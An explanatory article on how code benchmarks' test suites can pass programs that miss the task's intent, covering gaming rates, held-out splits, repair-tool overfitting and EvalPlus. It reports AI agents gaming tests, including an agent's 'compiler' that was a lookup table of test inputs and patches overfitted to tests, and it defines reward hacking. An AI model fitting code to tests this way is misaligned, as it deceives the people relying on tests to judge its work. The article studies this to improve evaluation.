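# Shallow and comprehensive test suites in code benchmarks: measuring the gap between passing tests and meeting intent

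## How tests stand in for intent in code benchmarks

A code benchmark is a collection of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well AI systems write software. In most benchmarks, a script runs each program on a set of inputs and records a pass if every output matches the correct one. This method takes little effort and is repeatable. However, a set of tests, or test suite, covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include, so a program can pass every test without doing what the person who set the task wanted.

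Researchers can measure how often this happens by running each program on two test suites for the same task. The shallow suite is a small or narrow set of tests that many incorrect programs can pass, and the comprehensive suite is larger or more demanding. The gaming rate is the share of programs passing the shallow suite that fail the comprehensive one. The term applies whether or not anyone meant to game the tests.

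### From task to verdict

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because the public code they had trained their model on already contained solutions to many published exercises. According to OpenAI's description of the dataset, each problem includes a prompt, a "canonical solution", a test script and the name of the function to call.

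In problem 58, for example, the prompt consists of the first line of a function called `common` and its docstring, the short description that Python programmers put inside a function. The docstring specifies that the function should return the "sorted unique common elements" of two lists and gives two examples. An AI model reads the prompt and writes the rest of the function. The grading script then calls the function on each test input in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the machine from harmful code.

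The script judges the output using an oracle, which supplies the right answer. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's work in 1978. In problem 58 the oracle is a written assertion, a line of code that fails unless the function returns, say, `[2, 3]`. For other problems the oracle is the reference solution, the program that the benchmark treats as correct. The script runs both programs on the same input and compares the results. Some oracles need no stored answer. In the copy of HumanEval on Hugging Face, the script for problem 38, a decoding task, encodes a random string and checks that the candidate program restores it.

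Code benchmarks usually count a program as correct only if it passes every test. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), which still uses HumanEval, follows this rule. Some benchmarks also give partial credit by reporting the share of tests passed.

Before researchers used tests to evaluate generated programs, they compared each program's text with that of a reference solution, often using BLEU, a machine translation score based on overlapping word sequences. But two programs can look quite different and behave identically, and Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones. They also argued for tests on the grounds that human developers use them to judge code, and in test-driven development turn the requirements into tests before writing any code.

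### Intent, specification and tests

Test-driven development works to the extent that the intent, the specification and the test suite agree. The intent is what the person who set the task wants the program to do. The specification is the written statement of that intent, which is a docstring in HumanEval and an issue report or a requirements document in larger projects. The test suite checks some of the behavior that the intent requires. HumanEval is simple enough that one can see where the three disagree.

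The task in problem 47 is to find the median of a list. One docstring example gives the median of -10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20 as 15.0. The correct median is 8.0, the average of the two middle numbers, 6 and 10, and the test script uses 8.0. The specification contradicts itself, and a model that followed the example would fail a correct test.

More often, a specification is incomplete. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, point out that docstrings often leave out which inputs are allowed or how the function should handle errors. Two competent programmers could then write different programs, both defensible, and only one might pass the tests because of a requirement the docstring doesn't state.

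A test suite can also check much less than a clear specification requires. Problem 34 asks for the sorted unique elements of a list, and its only test repeats the docstring's only example. A function that ignores its input and always returns `[0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123]` passes. Such a function would be a deliberate exploit, meaning a program written to satisfy the tests without attempting the task.

Let D be the set of inputs that the task allows, and let g(x) be the output that the task-setter wants for input x. A program f is correct if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. A test suite checks whether f(x) = g(x) for every x in a finite subset T of D. If the suite's expected outputs are right, every correct program passes, so passing is necessary for correctness. It is not sufficient, because f may differ from g on inputs outside T. Adding tests can rule out more wrong programs, but as long as some inputs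 remain untested, some wrong program will still pass, such as one that only looks up the expected outputs in a table.

In *EWD268*, Edsger Dijkstra made the classic argument that testing can reveal bugs but "never" show "their absence", since the possible inputs are far too many to sample. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception for functions with finitely many possible inputs, where one can test them all. HumanEval comes close in problem 75, which asks whether a number below 100 is the product of three primes, so 99 tests would cover every positive whole number in that range. Few tasks are so small, and HumanEval's test suites are far from exhaustive. Chen and colleagues report an average of 7.7 tests per problem, while Liu and colleagues count 9.6, or 7.3 without the random tests in four of the problems.

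### A wrong program that passes every test

Problem 58 shows how an ordinary mistake slips through. Liu and colleagues found it while building EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to existing benchmarks. On their conference poster, Liu and colleagues print the function that ChatGPT wrote. With shorter variable names, it is:

```
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
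    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line finds the elements that occur in both lists, and the third sorts them. `return shared` would have been correct at that point, but the last line converts the sorted list to a set and back. A Python set has no guaranteed order, so the conversion discards the sorting that the docstring requires.

The table shows the four original tests, followed by an input from the poster that exposes the fault.

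| First list | Second list | In the docstring? | Right output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 4, 3, 34, 653, 2, 5] | [5, 7, 1, 5, 9, 653, 121] | yes | [1, 5, 653] | [1, 5, 653] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | yes | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4] | no | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [] | no | [] | [] |
| [6, 8, 1] | [6, 8, 1] | no (new input) | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

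The program loses the order, but it returns sorted lists four times in a row because of a quirk in Python's standard interpreter, which josh.r (2019) explained on the language's issue tracker. In a very small set, the interpreter places each small whole number according to its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 have the remainders 2, 3 and 4, so they come out in ascending order. The number 8 has the remainder 0, so it comes out ahead of 1 and 6. In the top row, 5 and 653 share the remainder 5, so the interpreter moves one of them to another slot, but the list still comes out sorted. As josh.r noted, other versions or interpreters could produce a different order, so whether the program passes depends on the software that runs it.

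All four expected outputs are correct, and the docstring is clear about sorting. The only problem is that none of the test inputs would reveal a solution's failure to sort.

### False accepts and false rejects

The program for problem 58 is a false accept, an incorrect program that passes a test suite. The opposite error is a false reject, a correct program that fails a test suite.

| | Program meets the intent | Program does not meet the intent |
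|---|---|---|
| **Passes the suite** | right verdict | false accept |
| **Fails the suite** | false reject | right verdict |

These names avoid the ambiguity of "false positive", which can mean either error. Someone hunting for bugs counts an alarm as a "positive", while someone counting solved problems may use the word for a pass. Liu and colleagues, for instance, use "false positive" for false rejects in which the mismatch arises from a test input outside what the task allows.

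Problem 124, which asks whether a date is valid, shows how adding test inputs can cause false rejects when the reference solution is wrong about them. Its reference solution lacks a pair of brackets. Python evaluates "and" before "or", so a check meant only for months with 30 days rejects the 31st of every month, including the valid date 12-31-1999. No original test exposed this. If someone had added that date to the suite and taken the expected answer from the reference solution, the suite would have failed correct programs. Liu and colleagues found 18 such defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, affecting 11% of the problems, and rewrote all the solutions before relying on them.

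Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only right behavior, and complete if it accepts all right behavior. They define both terms against a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right, and concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. Their definitions concern the behavior that a tester observes, but a benchmark's verdict concerns a whole program, so even a flawless oracle is not enough, as problem 58 shows.

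An oracle can also be too loose. MBPP, another benchmark of short Python problems, has a task similar to problem 58 that asks for the shared elements of two lists (EvalScope's *mbpp plus* prints it as a sample). Its tests convert the outputs to sets before comparing them, which discards order. This suits the MBPP task, which does not ask for sorting, and ChatGPT's code from problem 58 would be a correct answer there. If problem 58's tests used the same comparison, a thousand extra inputs would not reveal that the code returns elements in the wrong order.

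### Thoroughness and visibility

Shallow and comprehensive test suites can each be visible to the program's author or held out, though people often confuse thoroughness with visibility. Tests are visible if the author, human or AI, can read them, run them or receive scores from them while working. The grader keeps held-out tests from the author until the program is finished.

MBPP is shallow and visible. The sample prompt from EvalScope includes the three tests and asks for code that passes them.

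HumanEval's tests are shallow and mostly held out. The model gets the docstring, and the test script runs afterward. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* describes the tests as hidden, which here means only that the prompt leaves out the test script. Half of problem 58's tests still appear in its docstring as examples, and anyone can download the whole dataset, including the solutions.

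A test suite can be both comprehensive and visible. Liu and colleagues published all of HumanEval+, their extended version of HumanEval, which averages 764 tests per problem. It works as a held-out check when used once on a finished program. If a developer runs it after every draft, it becomes a visible suite, and the drafts can still drift toward whatever it happens to test, despite its size.

Most measurements of gaming are meant to use the remaining combination, a test suite that is both comprehensive and held out. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents large tasks such as building a SQL database. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time, such as selecting rows, joining tables or grouping results. The held-out tests combine those features in a single query, as a real user would. The two suites are fairly similar in size, averaging 59 visible and 93 held-out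 tests per task, so the held-out suite is more thorough mainly because its tests combine features.

The model sees neither the HumanEval nor the HumanEval+ test script, so a lower score on HumanEval+, the larger suite, reflects its thoroughness. In SpecBench, the held-out suite is both more thorough and hidden from the agent, so either difference could explain a lower score. The agent may have tailored its program to the tests it saw, or it may have found the combined features harder to build.

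### Writing code against the tests

When a model writes only one program per problem, a shallow test suite mostly inflates its score. The problem is worse when the tests are also used to choose which programs to keep.

Selecting attempts by whether they pass the tests is enough to raise the risk of accepting a wrong one. Chen and colleagues reported that one of their models solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with a single attempt per problem, and 77.5% when they drew 100 attempts and kept one that passed. They used the same tests to select and grade the attempts, so a wrong attempt that passed could count as a success. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts at some problem are wrong but pass. Among 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one such attempt is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If another 1% are correct, a developer who keeps a passing attempt at random will keep a wrong one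 half the time.

Coding agents use tests to revise code as well as to select it. An agent in SpecBench receives the specification and the visible test suite, writes code, runs the tests, revises, and repeats. It can use each failing test to find where to make a change, but it gets no such signal for behavior the visible suite leaves out. Zhao and colleagues add that agents now write more code than developers can review, which leaves the test suite as the main check. In one of their runs, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was actually a lookup table of the test inputs.

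Developers also train models on test results. In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a program that passes its tests earns a reward, which makes the model more likely to write similar programs. A false accept therefore reinforces whatever produced the faulty program, as well as distorting a score, and a false reject trains the model to avoid something that was right.

Reward hacking means pursuing a high score on a measurable stand-in for a goal in ways that do not serve the goal. In coding, the stand-in is usually the visible test results, and the goal is a program that does what it was intended to do.

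ChatGPT's answer to problem 58 is a false accept, but there is little reason to call it reward hacking. The model had two of the tests as examples in the docstring but no test results to work from, and its unnecessary last line looks like a simple mistake.

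## Dividing the tests into a visible part and a held-out part

Automated program repair tools were revising code against tests well before language models could write code. Such a tool takes a buggy program and a test suite, then tries small edits until it finds a patch that makes every test pass. Researchers mostly judged the patches with the same tests, so any patch the tool returned was bound to pass.

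### One suite to build a patch, another to judge it

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) gave each program two test suites. The repair tool used the visible suite to produce patches, and the researchers scored those patches on the held-out suite. They said a patch overfitted if it passed the visible suite but failed held-out tests. The term comes from machine learning, where it describes a model that fits its training examples too closely to handle new ones.

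The programs came from an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis. Brun, Barr and colleagues had worked with an earlier version of the collection in *Evolution vs. Intelligent Design in Program Patching* (2013). The six assignments included finding the median of three numbers and counting syllables, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Students could submit as often as they liked before the deadline. After each submission, an automatic grader reported only how many tests they had passed. From these submissions the researchers collected 998 distinct buggy versions, each of which passed some tests in a suite and failed others.

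The instructor wrote the black-box suite from the assignment text alone, sorting the possible inputs into groups that a program should treat alike and taking one input from each. This produced 42 tests over the six assignments. The white-box suite has 53 tests based on the code of the instructor's solutions. KLEE, a tool that analyzes code to find inputs that reach its different parts, generated tests from these solutions. Where KLEE fell short, the researchers added tests by hand until the suite ran every branch of each solution.

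Smith and colleagues studied two repair tools. GenProg starts with a population of random patches, favors those that pass more tests, and recombines them. TrpAutoRepair tries single edits at random. Both tools only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program. Smith and colleagues ran each tool on the 778 program versions that failed at least one black-box test, using a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the black-box suite, with 20 attempts at each size. GenProg found a patch that passed all the tests it was given for 59.9% of them, and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%.

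The patches did much worse on the held-out white-box tests. The median patch from each tool passed 75.0% of them, and the means were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. These are shares of tests, not gaming rates, which are shares of programs. But a median of 75.0% means that at least half the patches failed at least one held-out test. Patches built against more of the black-box suite passed more held-out tests, although suite size explained little of the variation.

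The researchers then swapped the suites, and patches built against the white-box tests overfitted considerably more. The median assignment shows how this can happen despite full branch coverage. One student's program returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg's patch made the program return the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six white-box tests has a second number smaller than the first, and its input is 2, 0, 1, where the third number happens to be the median. The patched program passes all six tests, but it returns 8 for 6, 2, 8 and 2 for 8, 6, 2, when the median is 6 in both cases. The student's original program had passed six of the seven black-box tests, and the patched version passes five. The black-box suite caught the fault because the instructor had included all six orderings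 of three different numbers, while KLEE's inputs only had to reach every branch.

Smith and colleagues also scored the students' final submissions, and those failed held-out tests too. The difference between the students and either tool was not statistically significant, though the students' results varied more. This comparison is not robust, because in a technical report on an earlier set of 956 programs, Smith and colleagues had found GenProg slightly but significantly ahead of the students. The students never saw the tests, and the held-out scores don't show whether a student adjusted a program until the count of passes stopped rising or just overlooked a case.

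Smith and colleagues advised anyone evaluating a repair tool to withhold some tests from it, including some that run the same code as the tests that exposed the bug. Their own study used tiny programs written by beginners. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, Motwani, Soto and colleagues later studied overfitting in four repair tools on bugs from real Java projects.

### The same experiment with language models

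In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models overfit in the same way. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real issue reports from open-source Python projects. An AI system receives a report and the project's code and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, and checks that the project's existing tests still pass. An open issue rarely comes with a test, so some systems write one from the report and use it to select or revise their patches. The researchers treat this generated test as the visible suite and the developers' hidden tests as the held-out one.

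The researchers used 449 issues and two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. For each issue, one system, Agentless, produced a patch and another, e-Otter++, produced a test, both using the same model. If the patch failed the test, a model revised the patch, the test or both, up to 15 times.

| Model | Stage | Patches passing the generated test | Of these, failing held-out tests | Share |
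|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | before revision | 229 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | after revision | 251 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | before revision | 176 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | after revision | 198 | 71 | 35.9% |

Agentless did not have the e-Otter++ test when it wrote its patches, so the rates before revision show how many wrong patches pass a single generated test, much as wrong solutions pass HumanEval's small suites. Only the revisions were written against the test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22 more patches passed after revision, but 14 of them (63.6%) failed the held-out tests, nearly three times the rate before revision. These issues may also have been harder, since the first attempts at them had failed, and the study cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of revising against the test.

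In one issue, Django, a web framework, displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double. The generated test checked one small dictionary. The first patch failed this test, and the revised patch passed it. The revised patch converts the value to JSON and shows a blank placeholder if the conversion fails. One of the developers' tests uses a value that JSON cannot represent, and it passes only if Django shows that value as plain Python text. The revised patch fails this test because it shows the placeholder instead.

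Hiding the generated test during revision did little to help. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned whether the patch had passed and received some diagnostic information, but didn't see the test, 13 of 18 newly passing patches failed the held-out tests. Without the diagnostic information, 8 of 14 failed. These samples are small, but they fit the students' experience, since the students also saw only pass counts.

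Ahmed and colleagues also revised patches against the developers' own tests. This suite was better, but it still covered only the behavior that the issue was about. Of the patches that then passed it, 5.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.3% with GPT-4o broke something that the project's existing tests check.

Ahmed and colleagues contrast their work with Smith and colleagues' study, which predates large language models and uses student programs, and with a 2024 study by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, which found overfitting when a model makes repeated attempts at short problems until one passes. The 2024 study did not cover whole repositories or revision against tests. In the student experiment, an instructor who understood the assignment wrote the visible tests. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, the same model wrote both the patch and the test, so a misreading of the issue could end up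 in both, and the patch would pass. Ahmed and colleagues did not sort the failures into weak patches and weak tests, which would have required reading them one by one.

Newer agents still gain little assurance from tests they write themselves. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests for the new feature. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, the average pass rate on the hidden tests was 52.9% when the agent's last test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed.

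### Holding out a random part of one pool

Smith and colleagues had two suites with separate origins. A benchmark builder with a single pool of tests has to choose which ones to hold back, and the choice determines which failures can show up. An invented task makes the differences easier to see. A theater wants a function `price(tickets, member)`, with this specification: "Tickets cost $10 each. Orders of five or more tickets get 20% off. Members then get $5 off the order." Here is a program with a mistake:

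```
def price(tickets, member):
    total = 10 * tickets
    if member:
        total -= 5
    if tickets >= 5:
        total *= 0.8
    return total
```

It subtracts the member's $5 before taking the 20% off, so a member who orders six tickets pays $44 instead of $43.

The simplest way to divide a pool of tests is at random, so that the held-out tests resemble the visible ones. A program written without knowledge of the tests should then pass about the same share of both parts, on average. A consistent shortfall on the held-out part is therefore good evidence that the author fitted the program to the visible tests. The clearest case is a table of memorized answers, which passes every visible test and fails nearly every held-out one.

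Ordinary mistakes are much less likely to show up as a pass on one part and a failure on the other. Suppose that a pool has N tests, that k of them expose a certain mistake, and that the builder holds out h tests at random. The program passes the whole visible part only if all k of those tests are in the held-out part. The probability of that is

h(h − 1)…(h − k + 1) / N(N − 1)…(N − k + 1).

If 9 of 30 tests are chosen at random to be held out, a mistake that only one test exposes has a 30% chance of passing all the visible tests. That chance falls to 8% when two tests expose the mistake and 2% when three do. Usually, at least one of the tests that expose a mistake is visible, so the author can find and fix it.

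Suppose an author special-cases the visible inputs instead of fixing a mistake. If four of the 30 tests expose the mistake, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them is in the held-out part, where the special cases don't help. A random split is therefore fairly good at catching this kind of patching, and it gets better as more tests expose the same mistake.

Dividing the pool can't expose a mistake that none of its tests catch. A pool for the theater problem might test only members who buy one to three tickets and non-members who buy up to ten. The program above would pass every test, because none has a member buying five or more. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) held out a random 30% of tests, up to ten per problem, and rule-of-thumb solutions still passed both parts because the pool was poor.

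A split can also hide most of the tests. In an experiment on HumanEval and a set of LeetCode problems, *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows the model at most three tests per problem and hides the rest. Many wrong programs can pass three tests, so the hidden tests catch more ordinary mistakes. For the same reason, passing the visible tests and failing hidden ones is weaker evidence that a program was fitted to the tests, and *Countdown-Code* does not count a program as reward hacking on that basis alone.

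### Holding out combinations and edge cases

A builder can instead show the author simple tests and hold back demanding ones, as SpecBench does. For the theater, the visible tests might be one ticket for a non-member ($10), six tickets for a non-member ($48) and one ticket for a member ($5), so that each rule appears on its own. The held-out tests include six tickets for a member, which the faulty program gets wrong.

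*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) divides tests in a similar way, but it tests an AI agent's behavior, such as how it handles refunds, rather than a program's output. The main test for each decision the agent has to make is visible. Some hidden tests reword the same request or use values exactly on a boundary, such as an order right at the refund threshold. Others change the input in a specific way and check that the output changes to match. Between 30% and 60% of the tests are hidden, depending on how complex the specification is. In the theater example, a boundary test would be an order of exactly five tickets. A program that gives the discount only above five would pass the visible tests but fail this one.

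Held-out tests that combine features from the simple visible tests catch parts that work separately but fail together, as well as rules that a program applies only in typical cases. They also catch memorized answers, since their inputs are new. They can miss a fault in any feature that the benchmark builder forgot, because both sets of tests come from the same list of features.

With this kind of split, unlike a random one, a lower held-out score may only mean that combined features are harder to build, an ambiguity already seen in SpecBench. Someone who stopped as soon as the visible tests passed could have written the faulty theater program, but so could someone who misread the word "then".

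### Holding out tests at a higher level

Tests also differ in how much of the software they run. A unit test calls one function or object by itself. An integration test runs several components together, and an end-to-end test runs the whole system roughly as a user would. A builder can show the author the lower-level tests and hold back the higher-level ones, which catch faults that appear only when the whole system is running.

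In *GameEngineBench*, La, Jo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the lower levels miss. Their benchmark has 110 tasks from nine projects built with Unreal Engine 5, a video game engine. In each task, an agent must write C++ code to restore a feature that was removed from a working game. The reference solutions add a median of 389 lines. In a multiplayer game, one copy of the program acts as the server, which holds the official state of the game and sends updates to the players' copies, the clients.

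Each level of testing can check something different about a character's health. A static check, which inspects the source code without running it, can confirm that the programmer marked the health value to be sent to clients. A unit test can check the damage calculation, and an integration test can check that damage reaches a character in a simulated game world. Only an end-to-end test with a server and a client can confirm that the player on the other machine sees the right number. The suites contain 253 unit, 498 integration and 362 end-to-end tests.

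Eleven combinations of model and agent software attempted every task once, for 1,210 submissions. Of these, 493 passed every static, unit and integration test, but 209 of the 493 failed at least one end-to-end test. If the static, unit and integration tests are treated as the shallow suite, the gaming rate is 42.4%. Without the end-to-end tests, each combination's apparent solve rate would have been 12.7 to 20.9 percentage points higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting would have ranked second instead of fourth.

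The 42.4% depends heavily on how many lower-level tests a task has. On tasks that include integration tests, 69 of 269 submissions (25.7%) failed at the end-to-end level, compared with 140 of 224 (62.5%) on the remaining tasks. Some of those remaining tasks have almost no lower-level tests. One task, which fills a map with objects that must match on every player's machine, has a single end-to-end test as its only test. All eleven submissions compiled and failed it, but the definition above counts them as having passed the lower levels because the task has no tests at those levels. The 25.7% is a better estimate of what end-to-end tests add to a reasonably full set of lower-level ones.

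The agents could not see tests at any level. They could compile their code, but they had instructions not to run the game editor or any automated tests. So the 209 failures show how much the lower-level tests miss, and none can come from fitting code to visible tests. If agents could see the lower-level tests and work against them, the rate might rise or fall, because they might fix more real faults or might stop as soon as those tests passed.

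La and colleagues also measured how many faults their tests detect. They copied the reference solutions for 72 tasks and put one deliberate fault in each copy, which gave 567 mutants. The full suites rejected 550 (97.0%). The table gives, for each level, the share of mutants rejected by at least one test at that level.

| Type of fault | Mutants | Unit | Integration | End-to-end | Full suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
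| Error inside one function | 207 | 32.9% | 50.7% | 42.0% | 97.1% |
| Inconsistency between files or classes | 91 | 15.4% | 45.1% | 53.8% | 96.7% |
| Steps at the wrong time | 76 | 19.7% | 42.1% | 51.3% | 94.7% |
| Server and client out of step | 67 | 0.0% | 11.9% | 85.1% | 97.0% |
| Declarations kept, behavior removed | 110 | 28.2% | 49.1% | 41.8% | 98.2% |
| Other | 16 | 18.8% | 62.5% | 18.8% | 100.0% |
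| All | 567 | 23.1% | 44.1% | 49.6% | 97.0% |

End-to-end tests are almost the only ones that detect mismatches between the server and a client, while integration tests are better at catching errors inside a single function. This is because La and colleagues tested each requirement at the lowest level that allowed it to be fully observed. End-to-end tests alone would have missed half of all the mutants, so a benchmark builder who holds out only these tests gets a held-out suite with large gaps.

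The 97.0% figure is probably too high because La and colleagues had used the same mutants to find and strengthen weak tests. They call it an upper bound for faults not already used to improve the suites. Mutants may also differ from the mistakes that agents make. Most of the 17 surviving mutants went undetected because a test ran the faulty code but checked too little. In one, a timer that should repeatedly send new computer-controlled players into the match goes off only once. The test checks that the timer is running at the start of the match but doesn't wait for a second wave.

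### Conditions for a fair split

However a benchmark builder divides the tests, failing a held-out test counts against a program only if its author could have known what the test requires. Zhao and colleagues set two conditions for SpecBench: the held-out tests add no requirement beyond the specification and the visible tests, and a reference solution passes both suites. Here are some possible held-out tests for the theater.

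| Call | Expected result | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| `price(6, True)` | 43 | Fair. "Then" settles the order of the discounts. |
| `price(5, False)` | 40 | Fair. "Five or more" includes five. |
| `price(0, False)` | an error | Unfair. The specification does not mention empty orders, and its arithmetic gives 0. |
| `price(6, True)` | 44 | Wrong. It contradicts the specification. |

A correct reference solution returns 43, so running it exposes the last test. It may not expose the unfair test, because if the same person wrote the reference and the test, the reference probably also raises an error for empty orders and passes. If the specification had instead read "Members also get $5 off the order," the discounts could be applied in either sequence. A test that required 43 would then be unfair, but the reference would still pass it. A reference solution can therefore show that the tests are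 possible to pass, but somebody still has to compare each test with the specification.

La and colleagues did much of this comparison. They linked 1,032 of their 1,114 tests to the specific requirements they check. While building the tasks, they had one AI model attempt each task and another review the result for tests that were too strict or that the specification did not support. They confirmed that the starting project failed the tests for the missing behavior, since a test that already passes can't show whether that behavior has been added. Every reference solution passed its suite in two separate grading runs. Two game developers then reviewed 195 graded submissions and upheld every verdict, though they initially disagreed about three of the 30 submissions they both reviewed, partly because the specification was ambiguous.

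This review matters more when an AI system writes the tests. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents built test harnesses from written specifications and could consult a reference implementation. No agent produced a faithful harness for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. The false alarms came from checks that were stricter than the specification, like the theater test that requires an error for an empty order.

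The names that held-out tests use are an easy requirement to overlook. A test that calls `price` fails if the function is named `ticket_price`, even if it works correctly. In *FeatureArc*, 1,304 stages failed the hidden tests for the new feature, and in 236 of them the hidden suite did not compile with the agent's code. The agent caused 228 of these compilation failures, and 61.4% of those were mismatches such as a missing name or a parameter of the wrong type.

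Whoever writes the code often picks up names and conventions from visible tests, so hiding a test can also hide part of the specification. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared runs with and without access to the tests for earlier requests, keeping the tests for the current request hidden throughout. For the two models with clean data, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, seeing the earlier tests raised scores by 4 to 5 percentage points, whether the agent was building on its own earlier code or on a human's. The earlier tests helped agents avoid breaking existing features and also showed them names and conventions that the next hidden tests relied on. A benchmark builder who moves such tests into the held-out part needs to write those names and conventions into the specification.

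## Building a comprehensive suite for small programming problems

Held-out tests are useful only if wrong programs fail them. For a short problem, a computer can quickly generate thousands of inputs, but many will be redundant, some will be invalid for the task, and each must be paired with the correct output. EvalPlus, which Liu and colleagues built to extend HumanEval, handles each difficulty in a separate step. Later projects have reused its design or tried to improve on it.

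### Generating the inputs

EvalPlus begins by prompting ChatGPT with a problem's reference solution, a few existing test inputs and a request for more inputs that are difficult or unusual. Three versions of the prompt produce about 30 seed inputs per problem. Since ChatGPT can read the reference solution, it can often follow rules about valid inputs that a random generator would break. For example, it can write a palindrome for a function that expects one, which a random generator would almost never produce.

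Asking a model for thousands of inputs would be slow and expensive, so ordinary code makes the rest by altering the seeds. It picks a random input from a pool, changes it slightly and adds the result to the pool, where it can be changed again. The possible changes depend on the type of data, so Liu and colleagues call the technique type-aware mutation. A number goes up or down by one. A string loses, repeats or alters a piece. A list can lose or repeat an item, or gain an altered one, so `[6, 8, 1]` might become `[6, 8]` or `[6, 8, 2]`. The code aims for 1,000 new inputs per problem within an hour. Type-aware mutation changes test inputs, whereas the term "mutant" refers to a faulty copy of a program.

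Small changes can turn a valid input into one the task does not allow, so Liu and colleagues wrote contracts for 83 of the 164 problems. A contract is a line of code such as `assert n > 0` that rejects an invalid input before the function runs. Without it, the suite might include a test for the −3rd prime number, and correct programs could fail for handling that input differently from the reference solution.

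### Comparing outputs with a reference solution

The reference solution is the oracle for each remaining input, an approach called differential testing. The candidate's output must match the reference solution's exactly, except that decimal numbers may differ by a millionth, or by whatever margin HumanEval specifies. On each input, the candidate gets four times as long as the reference solution took, or 200 milliseconds if that is longer. The original HumanEval script allowed three seconds for a whole suite, which would be unreasonable with hundreds of tests.

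With this method, every expected output depends on one program. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the 164 reference solutions and compared them with the originals, they found the 18 defects mentioned earlier. Ten of the original solutions had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025) reports a slightly higher count, with 21 of the 164 original solutions failing the extended tests. Some of the extra failures may involve behavior that the docstring leaves open. Rewriting the solutions does not settle such cases, because whoever rewrites them also has to choose an interpretation, which every generated test then enforces.

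### Effects on scores and rankings

HumanEval+ has about 80 times as many tests as the original, and a reduced version, HumanEval+ Mini, keeps only the most useful ones.

| Suite | Average tests per problem | Median | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.6 | 7 | 1 | 105 |
| HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 982.5 | 12 | 1,100 |
| HumanEval+ Mini | 16.1 | 13 | 5 | 110 |

Liu and colleagues evaluated 26 models, and nearly all of them scored lower on HumanEval+. GPT-4 wrote one program per problem, of which 145 (88.4%) passed the original tests and 125 (76.2%) passed HumanEval+. Twenty of the 145 therefore failed the larger suite, a gaming rate of 13.8%. GPT-4 saw neither test script, so these failures are mostly ordinary mistakes.

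Some models' scores fell more than others' on HumanEval+. ChatGPT dropped from 73.2% to 63.4%, while Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, dropped from 71.3% to 67.1% and overtook ChatGPT. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, another open model, tied with ChatGPT on the original tests but scored higher on HumanEval+, with 64.6%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the original tests had ranked the models wrongly.

The evidence for a change in ranking is weaker than the evidence for inflated scores. WizardCoder's lead over ChatGPT on HumanEval+ is only two problems. Liu and colleagues also estimated each model's chance of success from 200 randomly sampled programs per problem, and by that measure both suites rank Phind first, ChatGPT second and WizardCoder third. The order changes only when each model writes a single program for each problem.

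*CodeChat-Eval* (2026), which tests how models revise code over a conversation, still uses EvalPlus for grading. It lists averages of 784 tests per problem for HumanEval and 105 for MBPP, which originally had three per problem. But current models make few of the mistakes that HumanEval+ can detect. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), frontier models got 3% to 12% of their first attempts wrong on a sample of 24 problems. These were ordinary logic errors, such as a loop that stops one number too early, and almost any test that exercised the faulty code would have caught them.

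### Coverage, mutants and caught wrong answers

Running hundreds of tests on every program takes time, so Liu and colleagues looked for a small subset that would catch nearly as many wrong programs. They listed requirements that the full suite meets, then searched for the fewest tests that meet them all. This is a set cover problem. Solving it exactly can take too long, so EvalPlus uses a greedy method that repeatedly adds the test that meets the most remaining requirements.

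The theater function from the previous section shows how this works. A correct version is:

```
def price(tickets, member):
    total = 10 * tickets
    if tickets >= 5:
        total *= 0.8
    if member:
        total -= 5
    return total
```

Suppose a test suite must catch four wrong programs, and four tests are available. In the table, 1 means the program fails the test and 0 means it passes.

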